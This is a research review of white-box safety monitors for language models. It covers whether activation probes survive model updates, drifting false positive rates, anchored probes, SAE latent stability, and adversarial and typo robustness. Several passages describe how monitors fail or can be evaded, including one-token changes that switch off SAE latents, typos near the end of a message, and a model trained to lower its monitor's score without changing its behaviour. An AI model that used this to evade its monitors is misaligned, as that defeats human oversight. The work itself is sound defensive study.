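In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. Duan ran 2,520 tests, varying the update, the monitor's target, the layer and the training sample.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the monitors' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8 to 3.3% of tests, depending on the quantization method. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a drop that large in 43% of tests. QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model, did so in 54%.

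The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmfulness and 21% for high-stakes situations. The figure was 8% for probes trained on XSTest, a dataset that pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones containing the same alarming words. Phone numbers and addresses are about as clear as concepts get, so a clear meaning did not protect the personal-information probes. Duan suggests that such narrow features may lie in directions along which activations vary little, which makes them easy for fine-tuning to displace. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models to remove personal information, which probably added to the damage.

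The information the probes relied on usually survived the update. In 42 tests, probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair without labels, which runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe works on them. Of 216 monitors, 111 were damaged, and this method repaired all of them. A monitor counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC.

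*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much less damage from more extensive training. The study trained probes on XSTest with four base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants. It then applied each probe to two later versions of the same model, the developer's chat model and one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

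If the two classes form equal, round clouds and the direction separating them rotates by an angle θ, the old probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the separation. For the reasoning models that would be 82 to 86%, but the probes kept 88 to 98%. This may be because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos also found that directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. A large rotation is therefore not good evidence that a monitor has failed.

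Layer choice may explain part of the disagreement with Duan. Tsatsos selected layers where the classes were easy to separate, whereas Duan averaged over six fixed layers. But no experiment has isolated its effect, and the studies also used different kinds of training.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied how model updates affect a probe's threshold. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to an updated model. In 18 comparisons using 16 public updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the monitors would have counted as damaged under Duan's criteria.

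The false positive rate often changed a lot. Nine comparisons started from base models, mostly moving to the corresponding chat model, and the rate at least doubled in eight of them. In the worst case, between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. In the other nine comparisons, which mostly involved models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Prompt formatting also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

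The one large fall in the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught is potentially more dangerous, because a safety team would see fewer alarms and might think nothing was wrong. When Mistral's chat model moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, that share fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

The monitors that Tsatsos judged reusable by their AUROC also flagged harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of these prompts on the original models and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models. The probes were therefore still responding partly to the appearance of harm when applied to the new models.

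A team can check for this failure without new labels if it has kept the harmless prompts that it used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim run these prompts through the updated model and estimate the change in the false positive rate as

[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Here T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across many layers of the first group of models, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much.

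Setting a new threshold on 1,000 of the stored prompts brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons that started from base models. But a new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after it with the new threshold.

Mapping the new activations back to the old ones was less reliable. With one method of fitting the map, the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases tested, including some where the update alone had barely changed the rate. With another method, it missed by that much in 13 cases. A repair can therefore succeed by Duan's measure and still leave the monitor's false positive rate off target.

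### Comparing each input with shared examples

A more ambitious approach is to describe activations in a way that doesn't depend on one model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* does this with anchors, a fixed set of examples that every model processes. Let g(x) be a list of a model's activations for input x at all its layers. The input's relative representation is the list of angles between g(x) and the activations for each of the k anchors:

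R(x) = (angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k)))

An input can be represented by a list of the angles between its activation and the activations of k anchor inputs. If a new model's activations differ from the old model's only by a rotation, these angles stay the same. The list also has k entries whatever the model's size, so a probe trained on one model's lists can run on another's. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and they don't need labels.

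Ordinary probes transferred between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance on trivia questions, even though the two models' activations have the same length.

The table gives AUROCs for anchored probes and for ordinary probes trained directly on the target model. The last column uses the source model whose probe transferred best to other models, a choice made without labels from the target.

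| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the correct answer, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Identify the correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Detect unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Detect unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Predict whether a maths solution will be right | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

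Transfer worked well for MMLU and maths, but safety monitors lost more performance. The maths probe also failed completely when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUROC of 0.524, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the model did contain information that the transferred probe could not use.

Anchors sometimes helped when only the data changed. On the same model, probes trained on competition maths and tested on school maths had an AUROC of 0.753 with anchors and 0.630 without. For safety labels from a guard model, the average AUROC was almost the same, at 0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without.

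The team also fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals, using LoRA and QLoRA. On XSTest, AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.042 for anchored probes. But the anchored probes combined six layers, while the ordinary ones each used one. Anchored probes limited to one layer did worse than ordinary probes on the larger Qwen model, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers. The fact that rotation preserves angles is also not the main explanation, because these results compared the new activations with the anchors' old ones. Recomputing the anchors' activations with the fine-tuned model didn't reliably help.

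The coordinates of a relative representation are readable in a weak sense, since a person can look at each anchor, but nobody chose the anchors as reasons for a verdict. In a test where only about 21% of the anchors were matched correctly between two models, the probes still kept more than 90% of their AUROC. They seem to depend more on the broad arrangement of the examples than on what any one anchor means.

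### Do readable latents match better across models?

After updating a model, a developer can keep using SAE latents by applying the old SAE to the new model or training a new SAE. Tsatsos describes two studies of applying the old SAE. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version, but an SAE for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model transferred poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs from base models reconstructed chat models' activations 7 to 8% worse. The latents remained relevant but fired in different patterns.

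These results mainly concern reconstruction, and good reconstruction alone doesn't show that a monitor still works. Each latent also has its own cutoff for firing, so a shift in the activations could make it fire too often or too rarely, as happened with the probes' thresholds. The direct test would be to compare a probe on latents with a dense probe before and after the same model update, but there seems to be no such published comparison.

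With a new SAE, someone has to find the old latents again, and many may be missing even if the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a match in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Shared latents tended to have more accurate descriptions, but some that appeared in only one SAE were also easy to describe, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

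Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between training runs, with a smaller model, a smaller SAE and a looser rule for matching latents. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and a latent had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The latents that almost always reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word.

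The descriptions of stable and unstable latents also differed. "Phrase" appeared in 32.0% of descriptions of stable latents and 4.1% of those of unstable ones, while "substring" appeared in 11.3% and 38.9%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that the kind of meaning matters, since latents for phrases and broader ideas recurred more often than latents for fragments of words. But a latent that reappears in every SAE for one model might still fail in the next model or on new data.

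More training data makes latents more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, even though reconstruction was already good with much less data. Looser matches can be misleading. One latent described as responding to medical topics was matched with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. A monitor that automatically replaced each old latent with its nearest match could therefore track a different feature under the old name.

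Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that don't recur across runs still collectively span similar subspaces, so different SAEs may be dividing the same region of activation space in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that SAE features span similar spaces across language models. This similarity would help explain why anchored probes can transfer even if individual latents have no exact counterpart.

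One clear advantage of named concepts is that their verbal definitions don't depend on any model's activation coordinates. A monitor that reads only text can apply the same definition to the old and new models, but it can't use their activations. If a monitor reads activations, someone still has to locate the concept in the new model. Labelled examples can help, but they could also be used to retrain a dense probe.

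## Adversarial pressure: is meaning harder to fake?

Most of the shifts so far arose independently of the monitor. An adversary changes inputs to evade it, and many people expect meaningful features to have their greatest advantage here. Artifacts are easy to erase, because a forger can simply save a picture again at lower quality. Changing a meaningful feature should require changing the content itself. Someone who wants help with a weapon, for example, can't get it from a request that leaves out the weapon.

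The argument that meaning is harder to fake overlooks the difference between a feature and the monitor's measurement of it. Let c be the feature in the world and ĉ = g(x) the monitor's measurement of it from the input x. The monitor's output depends on ĉ, so an adversary who can change ĉ with a small change to x doesn't need to change c. The argument therefore requires that c is hard to change and that ĉ follows c closely, even on inputs designed to make the two differ.

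### What costs an adversary something

Artifacts are often so easy to erase that people do it by accident. In the tests by Haliassos and colleagues, compressing the videos nearly disabled Face X-ray but did little harm to the lip-reading detector. Resizing may also have disabled NPR, while a detector using CLIP features still worked on the resized images. In text, the experienced readers' vote was still almost perfect when some of the AI articles had been paraphrased.

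These comparisons favour the higher-level cues, but the reason may be their scale rather than their meaning. Nobody chose the CLIP features for their meaning. A mouth covers many pixels and moves over many frames, so compression leaves most of the evidence intact, whereas poor video quality can hide a pulse, which is just as meaningful.

Some nameable features are also easy to change. A language model can avoid the word "testament" and still write the article. Changing a feature hurts the adversary only if they need it, as someone seeking help with a weapon needs to convey what they want. Kühne and colleagues' stable blanket follows a similar principle by leaving out effects that people can tamper with, regardless of their meaning.

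A monitor may fail to measure a feature even when the adversary needs it. Smith and colleagues' dense probe recognized harmful intent in jailbreaks absent from its training data, but nobody had written those jailbreaks to evade the probe. Kramár and colleagues' improved probes did not significantly lower the success rate of attackers who adapted to them.

### Predictive patterns that nobody can see

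An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced many such errors to patterns that really do predict the label. In their definitions, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

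E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after the most damaging change δ from an allowed set Δ:

E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

For example, suppose f is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on 90% of images. Then E[y·f(x)] = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the allowed changes can reverse f on 20% of the images, all of them images where it agreed with the label, agreement falls to 70% and f is 0.4-robustly useful (0.7 − 0.3). If they can reverse f on every image, the second expectation is −1, and the feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature because its objective depends only on how well they predict the label.

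To show that non-robust features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only those features predicted the label well. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, chose the new label "cat", and changed the pixels imperceptibly until a trained classifier labelled it a cat. They saved the altered photograph with the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looks like mislabelled photographs. The team trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

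| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new label determined by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the new classifier got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right. If every dog is labeled "cat" throughout training, a classifier that learned the visible shape of a dog would call ordinary dogs cats. The new classifier must therefore have learned a good deal from patterns that people can't see.

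Part of the result with random labels has another explanation. Goh (2019) suspected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations had also added faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that used only robust features and was trained on the randomly labelled images reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary ones. With the other labelling rule it reached 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so these traces don't seem to explain that result.

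Some adversarial examples involve no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes alterations that fooled one network but carried over to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual kind. A classifier trained on these altered images was only 2.5% accurate on ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both findings. The smallest successful changes often exploited a quirk of one network, while larger ones mostly altered patterns that other networks also use.

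Researchers also dispute how useful the invisible patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied four training methods, three of which learn without labels, to images containing only robust or only non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features preserved as little as 31% of a method's accuracy with ordinary images, while robust features always preserved at least 79%. The invisible patterns seem to help mainly with the labelled training that most monitors use.

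A fragile feature need not be an artifact. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a monitor could rely on the right part of the animal and still be easy to fool.

### Fragile features under ordinary corruption

The training and test images in these experiments came from the same collections, so the results don't show what happens after a distribution shift. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, which discourages reliance on non-robust features. The corrupted images had defects such as blur, noise or JPEG compression. The table gives balanced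 accuracy in percent for two of the sets.

| Images | Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | Ordinary | 88.6 | 24.9 |
| Tissue samples | Against small changes | 76.1 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9 | 27.7 |
| Retinal scans | Against small changes | 72.6 | 60.9 |

The robust networks had both a smaller shift gap and a higher score on the corrupted images and on every other set except chest X-rays for pneumonia. This is good evidence for robust features, but only indirect evidence for meaningful ones, because the networks' training did not specify which signs to use. In the paper's one example, the robust network's saliency map concentrates on the kidney, while the ordinary network's looks almost like noise.

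The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the corruptions were artificial. Adding similar corruptions to the training data might have helped the ordinary networks too. A new hospital may also change things that this training doesn't address. In Taori and colleagues' tests on neighbouring video frames, networks trained in a similar way scored lower than ordinary ones.

Fragile patterns may sometimes mislead a network on unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with a robust one on 50,000 photographs. The ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true on 4.3%. When the team removed the finest detail from the photographs in that 4.3%, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. But it had been wrong on all of them by definition, so any change could only raise its score. Cropping 2%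 from the edges took about a third of the photographs out of this group, and nearly as many others took their place. Many of them may therefore be borderline cases rather than pictures with a misleading pattern.

### A costly feature with a cheap measurement

An example from Nakkiran shows that a measurement can be easy to disturb even when the feature it measures is not. The task is to tell nearly white images from nearly black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the training labels wrong. Overall brightness is the only useful feature, and a simple linear rule would still work if an adversary could change every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1.

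A standard network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, learned a very irregular boundary between the classes. Changes of 0.01 could then fool it on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The feature's meaning was the same in both cases, so the fragility came entirely from how the network had learned to measure it.

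A network can also measure a feature badly because it stores many features in few dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how this lets an adversary raise the score of a feature that is absent. Suppose that the feature's direction has a small overlap εᵢ with the direction of each of m other features. Activating each of those by a small amount δᵢ changes the score by

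Σᵢ δᵢ·εᵢ

With 100 other features and every δᵢ and εᵢ equal to 0.1, the total is 1, as much as the real feature would contribute at an activation of 1. If the signs were random, most of the terms would cancel and the total would typically be about 0.1 in size. Ordinary inputs therefore cause little error, but an adversary can choose changes that make all the terms have the same sign.

In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that packing more features into the same dimensions generally made a network easier to fool, and that adversarial training reduced this packing. They had only indirect evidence for a real image network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of its robust versions more accurately, as expected if those versions packed in fewer features. This explanation would apply equally to features with clear meanings.

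A similar problem could arise if developers trained a language model against its own monitor, because the model might learn to lower the monitor's score without changing the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

### Concept scores and SAE latents

Concept bottlenecks predict their concepts with ordinary neural networks, so they can have the same weakness. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) found that small malicious changes to an image could alter the predicted concepts, and that training on such changes made the models more robust. Rasheed and colleagues found that bottlenecks resisted weak and moderate attacks better than ordinary networks.

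In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute this apparent conflict partly to what each study measured. A bottleneck's final prediction may stay the same while its concept scores change. That may be acceptable for an automatic alarm, but not for a doctor who reads the scores as the reasons for the prediction.

The team compared a bottleneck with an ordinary classifier on generated pictures, either changing the generator's input slightly or switching some of the concepts it used to make the picture. On pictures of birds, the bottleneck's predictions changed more often than the ordinary classifier's at every level of change, but only one of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On ten broader classes of object, neither classifier's predictions changed much.

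The significant difference came from switching five of the 15 bird concepts. A bird that differs in five visible traits may belong to another species, so a changed prediction is not necessarily a mistake. This makes the result weak evidence that bottlenecks are more fragile, but it also does not support the idea that named concepts make a classifier robust.

For SAE latents, the evidence of fragility is stronger. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested short texts, including harmful requests of 10 to 20 tokens, on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Changing one carefully chosen token left only about 20 to 30% of the most active latents the same. The team could also switch off about 90% of the individual latents they targeted, including some with clear, consistent descriptions.

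Dense probes on the same activations, used to detect properties such as harmfulness or positive sentiment, were barely affected. Their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the information was evidently still in the activations after the latents had changed. But the changes targeted the latents, not the probes, so this doesn't show that a dense probe would resist an adversary who targeted it. The study also didn't test a monitor that combines many latents, which might keep working when some of them fail.

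Ordinary rewording was less damaging. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active latents but did not switch off any of the five strongest ones tracked for each text. A monitor that depends on a few strongly active latents might therefore survive ordinary rewording but still fail against deliberate changes.

### Typos and where a probe reads

Changes that aren't designed to fool a probe can still disturb it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the user's message. They then added about three typing errors to each message, mostly near the end, such as a wrong neighbouring letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. In a separate check with three language models, which included some cases with much heavier errors, an AI judge found that the models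 understood the intent the same way despite the errors in 94.6% of cases.

The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC also failed to reflect most of the loss at the operating point after some of the model updates that Shire and Kim studied.

The cause was local. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, and the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. If an activation of length R rotates by an angle θ, the score of a probe with weights w can change by at most

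2R·‖w‖·sin(θ/2)

This limit is about 0.85·R‖w‖ for a 50° rotation and 0.09·R‖w‖ for a 5° rotation. A probe that reads the last token of the message is therefore highly vulnerable to an error in the last word. A more flexible classifier at the same position lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so the linear probe's simplicity did not cause its loss.

The table shows how many percentage points of detection each probe lost at a 1% false positive rate.

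| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network on every token, then an average | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest values over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message dilutes a few errors, but not errors spread throughout it. Attention and maximum values did better because they can give less weight to the damaged tokens.

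David and colleagues also made the single-token probe more robust to typing errors. They added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, retrained the probe to read the activation at the end of that text, and removed the text before the model wrote its answer. Typing errors then reduced detection by only 0.6 points, from 99.3% to 98.7%, which closes 95% of the original gap. Adding typing errors to the training data instead left a loss of 3.7 points. Changing where the probe reads didn't require knowing what its direction means.

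The added text also helped somewhat with new sources of prompts, which were a much bigger problem than typos. On datasets it had not seen in training, the original probe's accuracy fell from over 99% to 77.5%, even with no errors added. The added text raised it to 81.5%. On the seven unseen datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from 38.9% to 47.2%.
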